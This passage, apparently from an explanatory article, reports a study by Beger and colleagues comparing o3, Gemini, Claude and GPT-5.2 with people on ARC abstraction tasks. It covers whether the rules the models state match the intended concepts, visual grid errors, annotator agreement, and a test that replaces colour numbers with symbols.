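With text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Its accuracy was 18 points higher than the share of tasks for which it stated the intended rule. For Gemini, the difference was 14 points. Accuracy didn't overstate Claude's competence in this way, because Claude often stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. Claude and o3 stated the intended rule about equally often, although their accuracy differed by 21 points.

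When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated all three models' competence, because they often recognised the concept but misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. o3 made such visual errors in 49% of its answers and Gemini in 77%. Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use it to analyse the image.

A model's stated rule is a reasonable guide to its behaviour, but it can't show how the model solved the task. In more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined, the rule matched the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct.

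The comparison with people is uncertain, partly because the earlier study collected rules only for correct grids and the researchers couldn't classify 18.8% of those rules. Of the rules they could classify, 91% were intended. But if all the unclear ones had been unintended or incorrect, people's share of intended rules would have been 74%, about the same as o3's. People also never saw the numbers that led models to some of their shortcuts.

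The classification depends on human judgement. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70. The models' answers also varied between runs. In three runs on 48 tasks, only 54% to 56% of the tasks got the same classification every time, though the overall share of tasks in each class was stable.

Even when people agree on which rule a task's designers intended, other rules are not necessarily worse. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule changed cells of one colour if they were next to an empty area connected to the grid's border. Beger and colleagues list this as a substitute for the concept of containment. But being connected to the border through empty cells is close to what "outside" means on a grid, and a programmer who coded the intended rule might well use the same test. If two rules give the same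 output on every grid, they differ only in wording, so preferring the more familiar one is a judgement about explanations, not about which function the model found.

Rules that depend on colour numbers are different, because the numbers are arbitrary and changing them can change the answer. Replacing the numbers tests for this dependence without requiring a judgement about anyone's intentions, much like renaming the trains in Prolog. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the numbers in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?", and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Some of the drop may come from symbols being less familiar to the model, but a solver that relied only on shapes and positions should have been able to ignore the change.
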